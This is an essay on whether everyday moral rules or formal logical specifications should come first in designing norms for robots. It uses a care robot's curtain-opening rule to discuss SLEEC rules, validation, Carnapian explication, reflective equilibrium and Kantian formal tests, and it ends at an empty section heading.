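# Informal moral rules or formal specifications first: the order of work in designing norms for robots

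## What an informal moral rule is and what a formal specification is

Norms for robots state what a robot ought or ought not to do, and the people who write them work with two kinds of text. An informal moral rule says what to do in ordinary language, so a reader needs no training in logic to understand it. A formal specification states required behaviour in a language with an exact syntax and semantics (an account of what every expression means), so that a machine can reason from it or check a design against it. People who want a robot to follow a moral rule normally end up with both texts, and have to decide which to settle first.

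*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) uses a robot that helps someone dress at home and also works the curtains to show how to get from values to instructions. In everyday language, the rule is that the robot opens the curtains when the user asks, unless the user is undressed. In that case it keeps them closed and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them anyway. Other researchers have since written this rule in several formal languages, which makes it possible to follow one rule from everyday language to running code.

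### From a principle to a structured sentence

The starting point is a principle, a general value that does not yet settle what to do. Three principles lie behind the curtain rule. Respect for the user's autonomy is the reason to open the curtains on request, and privacy is the reason for the first exception. The reason for the second is avoiding harm, because a refusal may upset the user badly. Anyone can argue about these principles, but they are so general that two people can favour both privacy and autonomy and still disagree about the curtains. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* that a designer learns from a principle at this level that the machine should respect privacy or well-being, but very little about how.

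That disagreement becomes visible in the everyday rule, because the rule ties a response to a situation. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) states that all such rules govern how a system responds to particular conditions, while its overall objectives come from elsewhere. The "unless" parts are exceptions, which the technical papers call "defeaters" or "hedge clauses".

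Almost anybody with a stake in the robot can criticise an informal moral rule. Townsend and colleagues want users, carers, health practitioners, advocacy groups, lawyers, ethicists and developers all to take part. They also mention that their own rule misses a case where the robot could open the curtains on an undressed user without exposing anyone, because it is night and the lights are off. A carer could notice this gap without knowing anything about the robot's software.

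The next form is a structured sentence, which puts the rule into a fixed pattern: when this happens, do that, unless something else holds. Researchers call the result a SLEEC rule, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms it draws on. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) gives a short version of the curtain rule in this style: "when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes unless underDressed". Each run-together word names something the robot can notice, do or measure, so it has to match a capability of the actual machine. The writer also has to fill in what the English left open, such as the thirty-minute limit.

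Feng and colleagues describe this language as very close to natural language and accessible to lawyers, ethicists and regulators. *Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents* (Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues, 2023) offers some support for this. Eight people, including lawyers, philosophers and roboticists, tried the rule editor and found the language intuitive, though they wanted clearer messages than the raw output of the checking program. This is thin evidence, since only eight people took part and they were giving feedback to the tool's own developers. It probably shows that a lawyer can write such a sentence, but not that the lawyer sees everything that follows from it.

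The structured sentence falls between the two kinds of text. A lawyer would read it as stilted English. It becomes a formal specification only when someone attaches a semantics to it. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) did this in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* by automatically translating each rule into a mathematical notation for processes that unfold in time. The semantics leaves the wording unchanged but gives one correct answer about what it requires.

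### Reading a formula, and running it

To write the curtain rule as a logical formula, *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2023) replaces each simple statement in it with a letter. Here *a* stands for "the user asks the robot to open the curtains", *d* for "the user is dressed" and *o* for "the robot has an obligation to open the curtains". Each letter is either true or false. The robot uses its sensors to determine whether *a* and *d* are true, and the rule to determine whether *o* is.

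Four words do most of the work:

- **Not**, written ¬. The formula ¬*d* is true exactly when *d* is false.
- **And**, written ∧. The formula *a* ∧ *d* is true only when both parts are true.
- **If... then**, written →. The formula *a* ∧ *d* → *o* reads "if the user asks and is dressed, then the robot ought to open the curtains". It is false in one case only, when the part before the arrow is true and the part after it is false.
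- **Entails**, written ⊨. Some statements entail another if every way of assigning true and false that makes all of them true makes the other one true as well.

The arrow makes *a* ∧ *d* → *o* true when nobody asks for anything, whatever the robot's obligations are, so it is safer to read "true" here as "not broken". The formula ¬*o* means that the robot has no obligation to open the curtains, which is weaker than an obligation to keep them shut. Troquard and colleagues give the stronger obligation a separate letter, whereas the English "should not open" could mean either.

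The robot uses entailment to get from a rule to a conclusion. Suppose the rule is *a* ∧ *d* → *o*, and the sensors report that the user has asked and is dressed. If *o* were false, the rule would be broken, so the rule and the two sensor readings together entail *o*, and the robot concludes that it ought to open the curtains. If *s* stands for an obligation to explain why the curtains are staying shut, *s* can be true or false without contradicting the rule or the readings. They therefore do not entail *s*, and the robot takes on no such duty. Troquard and colleagues run the same test on the full rule, three conditionals joined by "and", to make sure that it produces the obligations it should and no others.

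Criticism of a formula tends to come from logicians. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) objects to treating "unless" as a plain "or" when a rule has several exceptions, an objection that a robot's user would be unlikely to raise. Formal-methods researchers have mostly assumed, rather than tested, how well other people understand formulas. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL*, named after signal temporal logic, a notation for behaviour over time. They showed 62 adults, some with a background in formal methods, a series of robot specifications written in this notation. For each one, they asked whether every plan that met the specification would win a game of capture the flag. Participants picked the right answer out of three 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve specifications, so they did well on sound ones but were wrong more often than right on those that let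 the robot's side lose. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were prone to overconfidence.

These formulas were harder than the curtain rule, with 17 to 49 symbols each, and the task was to foresee their consequences, not just read them. One result still applies. Siu and colleagues presented some of the specifications as indented English text and found no significant gain in accuracy. Spelling out a formula in English words does not give a project an everyday rule that a carer can criticise.

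The last step is to write the rule as a program. Troquard and colleagues wrote the curtain rule in two logic programming languages, whose lines look much like the formula. When they entered a user who had asked for the curtains to be opened, was undressed and was highly distressed, the program returned the obligation to open them. Few people other than programmers can criticise a rule in this form, partly because programs contain material that has nothing to do with ethics. For example, this one lists a placeholder person, "someoneelse", as dressed, because the software needs at least one dressed person on record.

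### Norms for robots and norms for people

Many moral norms about robots never need to go through these steps. Asaro (2006), in *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, lists three things "ethics in robotics" might mean: the ethical systems inside robots, the ethics of the people who design and use them, and the ethics of how people treat them. The curtain rule is of the first kind. "Do not kick the care robot" is a norm for visitors, and "do not use a robot to deceive a lonely person" is a norm for whoever builds or deploys it. Similarly, Townsend and colleagues suggest that transparency norms may make it wrong to create machines that mimic care from the user's point of view.

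The visitor and the manufacturer can follow their norms as they stand, because they know roughly what abuse and deception are without a numerical threshold, can ask what a norm is for, and can fill its gaps with common sense. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) states the contrast with machines: "Prescriptions of good behaviour suffice for people, for machines we need algorithms." It illustrates this with the "cake or death" problem, in which an agent is unsure whether the ethical thing is to kill people or to bake them a cake. The problem would not trouble a moral philosopher, but an engineer has to address it because a machine has only the background understanding that someone put there. The robot therefore needs some test for "undressed" that its cameras and software can carry out.

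People can follow a norm meant for them without a formal version, though somebody may still want one, say to check a company's procedures against it. Sometimes a duty on people becomes a rule for the robot. The curtain rule only works if the robot can detect distress, and Townsend and colleagues note that emotion recognition may bring a legal duty to tell the user that such a system is in use. That duty falls on the robot's suppliers, who could perhaps meet it with a leaflet. If they have the robot tell the user instead, as in one of Townsend and colleagues' sample rules, they need a version of the duty that the robot can process.

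### Three meanings of "first"

Whether the everyday rule or the formal one comes first depends on what "first" means. A text is first in time if someone wrote it earlier, first in justification if it supplies the reason for accepting the other, and first in authority if it prevails when the two disagree.

The English version of the published curtain rule dates from 2022, and Troquard and colleagues' formula dates from 2023. The English rule also comes first in the order of justification. The formula has a distress condition because the English rule has one, and the English rule has one because of the principle of avoiding harm.

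Deciding which version has authority is harder, because the versions differ. In the formal version, Getir Yaman and colleagues' structured sentence of 2025, the robot has 60 seconds to open the curtains, or 30 seconds to refuse if the user is underdressed, but it must open them anyway if distress is above "medium". Townsend and colleagues' everyday rule has no deadlines or threshold, but it requires the robot to tell the user why the curtains are staying shut. The formal rule requires only a refusal, though an engineer could add an explanation. So a robot that refuses without explaining why breaks the everyday rule but follows the formal one, and whether it has behaved properly depends on which rule has authority.

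The same paper contains a second mismatch. It describes the robot's program as opening the curtains only if the user is neither underdressed nor highly distressed, and refusing in every other case. Read literally, this means the robot would refuse the users the distress exception was meant to help. This is probably a mistake in the description, since the automated check found that the program satisfies the rule. If the program had worked that way, a team that treated the rule as authoritative would have fixed the program, while a team that treated the program as authoritative would have rewritten the rule and left the curtains shut for the distressed user.

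The three kinds of priority can even belong to three different texts. Imagine that the staff of a care home write the English curtain rule in March. In June a philosopher shows them that it follows from a formal theory that ranks avoiding harm above privacy and privacy above autonomy, and they come to accept the rule for that reason. In September the home signs a contract under which the structured sentence binds the supplier wherever the wordings differ. The English rule is then first in time, the theory is first in justification, and the structured sentence is first in authority. (Townsend and colleagues deliberately leave their own principles unranked, and rely on the judgement of the people involved about which matters most in the setting.)

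Designers can order the work in four ways. They can start with rules, agreeing on everyday rules with the people affected and only then translating them into logic. They can start with theory, stating an ethical theory formally and deriving the robot's conduct from it. Charisi and colleagues describe a system of this kind, which ranks principles such as "do no harm" and picks the action that violates the ranking least. Designers can also start with judged cases, collecting verdicts on particular dilemmas and having a learning program extract a general rule from them. Or they can go back and forth, revising principles, rules and formal versions in light of one another until they fit together.

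## Reasons for settling the everyday rules first

There are four arguments for agreeing on everyday rules before translating them into formal specifications. One comes from the philosophy of science, where Rudolf Carnap worked out how an exact concept can replace a vague one. The others come from software engineering, the politics of who gets a say, and medical ethics. Some of these arguments support writing the everyday rule earlier, while others support letting it prevail in a dispute.

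### Clarifying a concept before replacing it

Carnap called it "explication" to replace an inexact concept with a more exact one that can serve the same purpose. In one of his examples, the everyday concept "fish", which once included whales, suits a fishmonger well enough. Biologists wanted a concept they could use in general laws, so they replaced it with one that Carnap labelled "piscis", roughly a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate, which excludes whales.

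Before anyone proposes the exact concept, Carnap wanted the vague one made "as clear as possible by informal explanations and examples", in a passage that De Benedetto (2023) quotes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, explains that this step singles out the context and purpose of the replacement. The logician Alfred Tarski, for instance, gave an exact account of "true" as it applies to sentences and left "true friend" alone. As an argument about order, this comes to:

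1. An exact concept is a good replacement only if it preserves the uses of the vague concept that matter for the purpose in hand.
2. Nobody can pick out those uses in the exact language, because the vague concept has no exact statement yet.
3. So people have to clarify the vague concept in ordinary language before they replace it.

Carnap judged an exact concept meant to replace a vague one by four criteria, each a matter of degree. Similarity means people can use the exact concept in most cases where they used the vague one. Exactness means explicit rules govern its use, within a connected system of concepts. Fruitfulness means it figures in many general statements, such as scientific laws or logical theorems. Simplicity applies to the definition and the laws, and mostly breaks ties. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, goes through Carnap's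 example of replacing "warmer", as people feel it, with temperature. Things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature, thermometers fix the rules of use, temperature appears in the ideal gas law, and the rules and laws are simple.

An engineer who has to replace "undressed" in the curtain rule faces the same trade-offs. Suppose the robot counts users as undressed when its camera detects bare skin on more than a third of the body. This definition is exact, simple and easy to prove things about. But it counts someone in swimming trunks as undressed and someone in a see-through nightdress as dressed. Whether that matters depends on the reason for the rule.

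The philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing an everyday concept with an exact one changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. Pinder thinks this well-known passage makes the objection look cruder than it is. Strawson's fuller point was that concepts serve purposes, and that people in kitchens and law courts have purposes that scientists do not share. If an object feels warm to one person and cold to another, they may wonder whether it is really either. A temperature reading does not answer them, because the puzzle arises only for the everyday concept.

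Carnap replied that many such problems come from loose wording, and that a problem which disappears in more precise language was never genuine. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, gives designers a more useful reply, which is that whether the subject has changed depends on the task. A botanist's "berry" includes bananas and aubergines but excludes strawberries, which works in botany but not in cooking. People should therefore state which departures from ordinary use are acceptable for their task. Brun concedes that Strawson has a valid point when the everyday concept is itself being studied.

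Moral rules for robots are close to that case. A user who feels exposed when the curtains open is complaining about being undressed in the everyday sense, and telling her that she was dressed by the robot's definition doesn't answer her complaint. Carnap's reply has little force here because her problem is genuine. Pinder, following Jonah Schupbach, distinguishes explications that put fruitfulness first, as scientists usually want, from those that put similarity first. A rule about privacy needs an explication that puts similarity first, and designers can judge similarity only if they have the everyday concept on record.

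Even so, Carnap's argument does not show that the everyday rules must be settled first. He asked for clarity, which does not require agreement. Two carers who disagree about when the curtains should open can still clarify what they both mean by "undressed". He was also writing about single concepts, whereas a rule combines several, and Brun treats the relation between a whole ordinary-language argument and its formula as similar to explication but not an instance of it. In practice, the steps also do not always stay in order, because, as Brun points out, trying out an exact replacement is sometimes the best way to discover that a word is ambiguous.

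### Having something to compare the formula with

Engineers use "verification" for checking a system against its specification, and "validation" for checking the specification against what people actually need. The validation argument runs:

1. A proof can show that a set of formulas is consistent, or that a program satisfies it.
2. Both can be true of formulas that require the wrong conduct.
3. To find out whether formulas require the right conduct, someone has to compare them with a standard that does not come from the formulas.
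4. So nobody can responsibly accept the formulas until such a standard exists.

A typing error illustrates the second step. The simplest version of the curtain rule was *a* ∧ *d* → *o*, which says that if the user asks and is dressed, the robot ought to open the curtains. Suppose someone types *a* ∧ ¬*d* → *o* instead. The robot now has a duty to open the curtains for users who ask while undressed, and no duty to open them for anyone else. This formula is as consistent as the original, and a program can satisfy it. A proof checker would therefore not detect the mistake, but anyone who has read the English rule will see it at once.

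*Engineering Moral Machines*, a report by Fisher, List and colleagues on a 2016 seminar of philosophers and computer scientists, describes formal verification as a way to test that moral reasoning works "as intended". Such a test requires somebody to specify what is intended. This is true even of tools that check for more than inconsistency. Calinescu and colleagues describe one that can detect when rules forbid something the robot is there to do (over-restriction), but only after people have separately listed what the robot must remain able to do.

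The standard can, however, be a set of verdicts on particular cases instead of a rule. Brun's example is the definition of a valid argument, which logicians test against stock cases like "All men are mortal; Socrates is a man; therefore Socrates is mortal". They would reject a definition that failed to count this argument as valid. A robotics team could likewise test a formula against nurses' verdicts on a few dozen situations without writing the rule in English. The team would still have to judge whether the formula fairly represents a given situation or sentence, since a proof inside the formal language cannot establish this.

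The validation argument also does not require people to write either text first. A team could write the formula in March and the English rule in June, and the comparison would be sound as long as the rule's authors did not derive it from the formula. In practice this is hard to guarantee, because people who have already seen what a robot will do may come to regard it as normal. This is probably a good practical reason to write the English rule early.

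### Who is able to object

The argument from legitimacy is about the people who have to live with the result:

1. People whom a robot's rules affect should be able to contest those rules before they take effect.
2. Users, nurses and lawyers can contest an everyday sentence, but seldom a formula.
3. So they should settle the rules in everyday language, and the formula should follow what they settle.

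Townsend and colleagues base their procedure's legitimacy on dialogue with the people affected, though they do not promise that it will produce agreement. Talking longer can reveal a deeper disagreement than anyone expected, and they think people may have to live with some moral conflicts. They do not think handing the question to a machine would solve this, because the parties would then argue about the machine's legitimacy instead. Fisher and colleagues add that a manufacturer that implements one moral code may be imposing its own culture's values on customers who do not share them.

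Siu and colleagues' experiment with robot specifications is fair evidence that formulas are hard to contest. The evidence that people are good at contesting everyday rules is weaker. A nurse may spot a single bad rule and still fail to foresee what happens when two reasonable rules apply at once. She could also object without reading anything, after watching the robot or a simulation of it leave the curtains shut, but somebody has to build the robot or the simulation first, and by then changes are likely to be expensive.

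The legitimacy argument best supports giving the everyday rule authority. If residents approve a rule in English but the contract lets the formula prevail wherever the two differ, their approval gives them little protection. The details engineers add also matter, such as the distress threshold in the later formal version of the curtain rule. That threshold sets how upset someone must be before the robot does as she asks, which is a moral question, so the people who approved the English rule have a claim to see the number too.

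### Making a principle more specific

The fourth argument comes from the moral philosopher Henry Richardson, who asked in 1990 how general norms apply to concrete problems. On one familiar account, people deduce the answer from a principle. On another, they weigh competing principles against each other, which Richardson found too intuitive to help people solve a problem together. He proposed instead that they specify the principle by adding clauses about who, when, where, how and why until it fits the case.

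Townsend and colleagues apply this idea to robots. Under the single heading of dignity, their examples of conduct for a care robot include addressing users by their preferred title, such as Professor or Rabbi, letting them make their own tea if they like to, and leaving doors open so that they can move around. The argument about order is:

1. A principle tells a robot what to do only after someone has made it more specific.
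2. Many specific versions are compatible with the same principle, and choosing between them takes judgement about the situation.
3. Making the choice can lead people to revise the principle itself.
4. So designers cannot fix the principles in a formal theory and calculate the rules from them. People have to work out the rules by judgement.

Open doors, for example, support dignity in the sense of moving about freely, but the legal version of dignity that Townsend and colleagues cite also requires privacy, which an open bathroom door does not provide. The word "dignity" does not settle whether free movement or privacy should give way, so someone has to decide, perhaps by making an exception for bathrooms and for bedrooms at night. In the process, they may conclude that "dignity" combined two principles. Townsend and colleagues accept this, and hold that applying a principle always involves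 judgement and can change people's most fundamental commitments.

The clauses added in specification can be arbitrary or self-serving. A supplier could specify "respect for autonomy" in whichever way needs the fewest sensors. Adding clauses also does not always remove the need for weighing. Beauchamp argues in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms* that conflicts between principles always require judgement, and he thinks it a merit of principles that they guide people without taking away their discretion. A robot that follows fixed rules cannot use discretion at the bedside as a nurse can, so whoever writes its rules has to exercise that discretion in advance, for situations they have not seen. This makes Richardson's point more pressing for robots than for people.

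Richardson's argument counts only against a project that relies on the theory to produce the rules with no further judgement from anyone, so it does not show that logic has to wait. Townsend and colleagues themselves suggest representing the steps from principle to rule in a logic that allows for exceptions. Such a logic can record a judgement and show what follows from it.

### The cost of waiting for agreement

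A critic can accept much of this and still reply that ordinary wording hides contradictions until somebody writes the rules down exactly. If so, a team that settles the everyday rules first does so without some of the most useful evidence.

The way scientists use the word "confirm" of evidence shows how hard a contradiction can be to notice. Two assumptions about it look harmless on their own: that whatever follows from a hypothesis confirms it, and that whatever confirms a statement also confirms everything that follows from that statement. *The New Riddle of Induction*, a 1950s lecture by Nelson Goodman that draws on work by Carl Hempel, shows that together they imply that every statement confirms every other. For any two statements A and B, A follows from "A and B", so by the first assumption A confirms "A and B". B also follows from "A and B", so by the second assumption A confirms B.

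Carnap found that people used "confirms" for two concepts. "E confirms H" can mean that the evidence E makes the hypothesis H likely, so that P(H | E), the probability of H given E, is above some threshold. It can also mean that E makes H more likely than it was, so that P(H | E) > P(H). The assumption that a hypothesis is confirmed by its consequences holds only in the second sense, setting aside hypotheses with no chance of being true and evidence that was already certain. People also assumed that evidence confirming a hypothesis confirms whatever that hypothesis implies, which is true only in the first sense. Both assumptions seemed obvious because people switched between the two meanings without noticing.

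Everyday rules for robots can conflict. Calinescu and colleagues found that a duty to call for help in a fire clashed with a ban on calling for help when a fallen user refuses it. Such clashes are a serious objection to finishing the everyday rules before anyone tries to formalise them, but not to drafting them first, because both rules must exist before anyone can find the clash. People then still have to decide which rule gives way.

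The critic can also say that the everyday rules may never be settled. Fisher and colleagues describe moral rules as often vague, dependent on context and in conflict with one another, and note that even moral philosophers disagree about the correct verdicts. They repeat T. M. Scanlon's case of Jones, who is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, receiving very painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now means interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, but he will be in pain for up to an hour if the rescue waits until the match ends. The case raises the question of whether it matters how many people are watching.

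A simple formal theory would decide the case by adding up well-being. If each of *n* viewers would lose an amount *v* of well-being and Jones would suffer an amount *s*, he should be left there whenever *n* × *v* is greater than *s*. But people disagree about whether well-being should be added up in this way, so the calculation will persuade only those who already accept the theory. Disagreement is therefore a problem for theory-first projects as well.

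People can also find it easier to agree on a rule than on the reasons for it. Fisher and colleagues observe that competing moral theories often recommend the same actions. Two carers who disagree about utilitarianism may still quickly agree on a rule about the curtains. If they can't, the project needs someone with the authority to decide by a set date, whether it started from informal rules or a formal specification.

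### Whether any list of rules is enough

Moral particularists go further and doubt that morality consists of rules at all. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known of them, argues that a feature which counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. A user's request is normally a reason to open the curtains, but it may be no reason at all if a visitor is bullying her into asking. On this view, no finite list of exceptions will be complete, because new circumstances can always change whether and how a feature counts.

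Alan Turing had a similar doubt in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality, even for something as simple as traffic lights. If a fault makes red and green appear together, stopping seems safest, but this may cause some further difficulty later. Turing did not think this counted against intelligent machines. He distinguished rules of conduct, which people can consciously follow, from the laws that govern how a body or a machine behaves. The lack of a complete rulebook does not mean that there are no such laws.

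The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* sets out an opposing argument. If an action is wrong, it is wrong because of other features it has, such as causing pain. Good judges notice these features and work out that the action is wrong. Unless this ability is inexplicable, they must have at least implicit knowledge of regularities that connect such features with wrongness, and moral principles state those regularities. The argument is weakest where it moves from implicit knowledge to principles that someone can write down, because people can know how to do something without being able to state a rule for it, as most do when they recognise faces.

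According to *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, W. D. Ross, an earlier philosopher who did believe in general duties, also thought people need judgement to resolve conflicts between duties and to see which duties are relevant to a case. Relevance is the harder problem for someone writing rules for a robot, because each rule fixes in advance which facts the robot checks. A robot with the curtain rule checks for a request, clothing and distress, but it does not check for a bullying visitor unless someone thought to include that.

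Particularism is not a reason to begin with a formal specification, because a specification is also a finite set of rules, and a program cannot fill its gaps with common sense as a nurse would. If particularists are right, designers should expect both the everyday rules and the specification to be incomplete, keep the robot to a narrow setting, and make exceptions easy to add. Townsend and colleagues already do some of this, with rules that hold only by default and an account of exceptions taken partly from Dancy.

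### Adjusting both sides

Some philosophers reject the choice between starting with general rules and starting with particular judgements. The classic statement of this view, in Goodman's lecture, is about logic. People justify an inference by showing that it follows the rules of logic, and they justify the rules by showing that they agree with inferences people accept. Goodman admitted that this looks circular, but he called the circle virtuous. People amend a rule if it leads to an inference they refuse to accept, and they give up an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to amend.

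John Rawls brought this method into ethics in 1971 and called its goal "reflective equilibrium", the state people reach when they have adjusted their principles and judgements to agree with each other. Suppose a carer points out that the curtain rule has a gap at night, when the lights are off. The team can add an exception to the rule, or they can remember the neighbour's security light and the carer can withdraw the objection. Richardson used the same idea to distinguish good specifications, which make a person's norms support each other better, from arbitrary ones.

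The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes two versions of the method. In the narrow version, people tidy up the judgements they already have. In the wide version, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology. People using the wide version can consider a formal ethical theory at any time, as one more source of arguments. It may change their minds, but they do not have to accept its results.

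In Rawls's account, the process starts with considered judgements, which people make when they are well informed, are not frightened or upset, and do not stand to gain or lose by the answer. Rawls called even the firmest of these "provisional fixed points". Catherine Elgin gives the initial judgements a presumption in their favour, since otherwise people could make their views consistent by ignoring whatever does not fit. Michael DePaul gives them no priority, and allows that people might abandon them in something like a religious conversion. Both accept that later reflection can overrule the initial judgements.

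So informal judgements do come first, though they can be overridden later. People have to supply them, because a robot has no common sense of its own. But these judgements need not be rules. The political theorist Alice Baderin doubts that members of the public have worked-out principles, and prefers to ask for their verdicts on particular cases, which have the advantage of being independent of the philosopher's theory. A nurse may well give a more reliable answer when asked what the robot should do for this resident this evening than when asked for a rule.

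Collecting such verdicts before showing anyone the formal version is also sensible. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order and framing of moral cases affected professional philosophers' judgements, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. They were not studying robots or formulas, but if the order of examples can sway philosophers, seeing the formal version first could plausibly sway a care home's staff.

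Rawls's conditions fit badly with the argument from legitimacy. Residents have the most to gain or lose from a care robot's rules, and some of them will be upset, so a strict reading would exclude the people with the best claim to be heard. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit offer a better model for designers. In their research on social disadvantage, they interviewed disadvantaged people and people who provide services to them, and revised their theory in response.

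*Is There a Defensible Conception of Reflective Equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) gives a systematic overview of the difficulties critics have raised for reflective equilibrium. One, from Richard Brandt, is that people's confidence in their initial judgements does not make those judgements credible, so the result may be a coherent fiction. If everyone on a care home's staff has the same wrong idea of what residents with dementia want, their rules and verdicts can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Defenders answer that the wide version of reflective equilibrium exposes such views to outside arguments and evidence. That only works if someone brings them in, which is another reason to consult people beyond the staff.

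Reflective equilibrium also has no natural end point, and Rawls doubted that anyone could fully reach it. A robot, however, goes into service on a particular day with a particular version of its rules. Its designers can keep revising both the everyday rules and the formal specification for the next version, but somebody has to decide which prevails when they conflict in the version in use, and mutual adjustment provides no way to make that choice.

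## Starting from a formal theory or from judged cases

Designers who do not trust everyday moral rules as a starting point can begin with a formal theory or with judged cases. Researchers using each approach have analysed the same small problem, in which a robot must decide whether to report a patient who refuses medicine, and their methods give opposite answers.

### Deriving rules from first principles

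In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), Hooker and Kim argued that designers should not rely on moral intuition, even that of professional ethicists. Irrelevant details can sway people's intuitions, and Hooker and Kim doubt that experts do better. They concede that the review they cite is about how ethicists behave. The order effects that Schwitzgebel and Cushman found among philosophers are better evidence. Hooker and Kim add that engineers build self-driving cars partly to remove human error from driving, so it makes little sense to reintroduce it through the cars' ethics. When ethicists disagree, their intuitions give a machine no guidance, though it may still have to act.

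Hooker and Kim start from the claim that to act, rather than merely move, is to do something for reasons. Every action therefore has the form "if these reasons apply, do this", which they call an action plan. This form suits programmers well. Their second premise is that if some reasons justify an action for one agent, they justify it for everyone to whom they apply.

Together the premises yield the generalisation test, a relative of Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on maxims they could will to be universal laws. An agent must be able to believe, without being irrational, that the reasons for the action would still hold if everyone who had those reasons acted on them. In symbols, agent *a*'s plan to do *A* for reasons *C* passes only if

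◇P( *C*(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*) ∧ ∀*x*( *C*(*x*) ⇒ *A*(*x*) ) )

From the inside out, the formula reads:

- *C*(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*): the reasons apply to *a*, and *a* acts.
- ∀*x*( *C*(*x*) ⇒ *A*(*x*) ): every agent *x* takes those reasons as sufficient for the same action.
- P: all of this is physically possible at once.
- ◇: *a* can rationally believe that it is.

The diamond comes from modal logic, the logic of what can and what must be true. Logicians call the system "quantified" because it can also express "every agent".

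Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, applied the test to a self-driving ambulance, treating the designer of its software as the agent. Suppose the designer plans for the ambulance to use its siren and lights whenever they would get it there sooner. If every ambulance did this, even on trips to the car wash, other drivers might well start to ignore sirens. The siren would then save no time, so there would be no reason to use it. A designer who knows this cannot rationally believe that the plan would still work if everyone adopted it, so the plan fails. A plan that kept the siren for emergencies would presumably pass, since ambulances already work roughly like that and drivers still make way.

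Kim and colleagues want to use observation to find out whether drivers really would ignore the siren. The theory determines what has to be true for the plan to be ethical, and evidence about drivers shows whether it is true. In a contribution to *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024), Hooker suggests using machine learning to assess whether such conditions hold. He also thinks exceptions need no special logic, because the test applies to an action together with its reasons, so a designer can write each exception into the reasons. The curtain rule would then list "the user is dressed or highly distressed" among the conditions for opening the curtains.

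The test doesn't help much with the curtain rule, though. If every care robot opened the curtains on request, whatever the user was wearing, the plan would still work. The same is true if every robot refused when the user was undressed, so both plans pass. The test is good for ruling out actions that succeed only because most people don't do them, such as stealing a watch from an open display or abusing a siren, but neither curtain plan depends on other robots acting differently.

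Hooker and Kim have two more principles for such cases. One forbids a plan that interferes with other people's ethical action plans, unless they have given informed consent. The other requires the agent to choose, from the plans that pass the first two tests, one that it can rationally expect to produce the most utility, meaning happiness or whatever else the agent values for its own sake. Applying this to the curtains would require a figure for how much embarrassment a morning's daylight outweighs, which the theory does not provide.

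### Describing the action and its reasons

Everyday judgement also enters earlier, when someone writes down the plan to be tested. Hooker and Kim imagine an ambulance driver who is stuck in heavy traffic, late for an appointment with his boss, and turns on the siren. The plan "use the siren when late for the boss in heavy traffic" passes the test because so few drivers are ever in that position that they could all do it without prompting a crackdown.

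Hooker and Kim prevent this by requiring an action plan to be as general as the agent's real reasoning. If the driver would also use the siren when late to collect his children from day care, his real reason is that being on time is important. A plan to use the siren whenever being on time is important fails, because the city would soon stop it.

This works for a person whose reasons exist before anyone writes them down. A robot has no reasons behind its rule, so the reasons must be the design team's, and the team may have conflicting reasons, or none until it has argued the matter out. Hooker and Kim accept that humans must identify the action plans, but say their method requires human judgement only in matters of fact. That is plausible for one honest programmer. But suppose a supplier writes "use the siren when carrying senior managers". Someone must then decide whether seniority is a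 real reason or a convenient way to narrow the plan, and will probably do so partly by considering whether it is a fair reason to get ahead of other traffic.

The newest work of this kind runs into the same difficulty. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, builds a logic for Kant's universal-law principle in which a maxim consists of an action and a purpose. The maxim is permissible only if the action would still achieve the purpose in a world where everyone with that purpose acted in the same way. Olson proves that the logic forbids three maxims: making a false promise to repay a friend in order to get travel money, murdering a rival candidate to secure a job, and never helping anyone in order to have more leisure. The proof about the promise goes as follows:

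1. Someone else also wants travel money, so in the imagined world that person makes a false promise to repay.
2. People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones, so in that world nobody believes them.
3. A promise that nobody believes does not bring in any money.
4. But anyone who acts on the maxim must take the promise to be a way of getting money, which contradicts step 3.

The method is attractive because none of these steps contains a moral premise. It also permits a surgeon to cut a willing patient to save her life, because the surgeon's maxim is permissible even though a murderer might make the same cut. In a simple list of rules, somebody would have to add an exception for surgery to the rule against causing harm.

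The factual premises are weaker than they look. Read literally, the second step means that a single false promise anywhere ends all trust in promises, which is untrue. Olson acknowledges that promising survives the occasional breach, and that the logic will need ways to express "few" and "most". The verdict also depends on how the act is described. If the murderer's maxim mentions only "destroying a collection of cells", which is accurate but incomplete, the logic may permit the murder. Olson concedes that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgement. Olson also leaves circumstances out of maxims for now, because people could tailor them to get the verdict they want. This makes the curtain rule, which consists mostly of circumstances, awkward even to state.

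### Proving that each action is permitted

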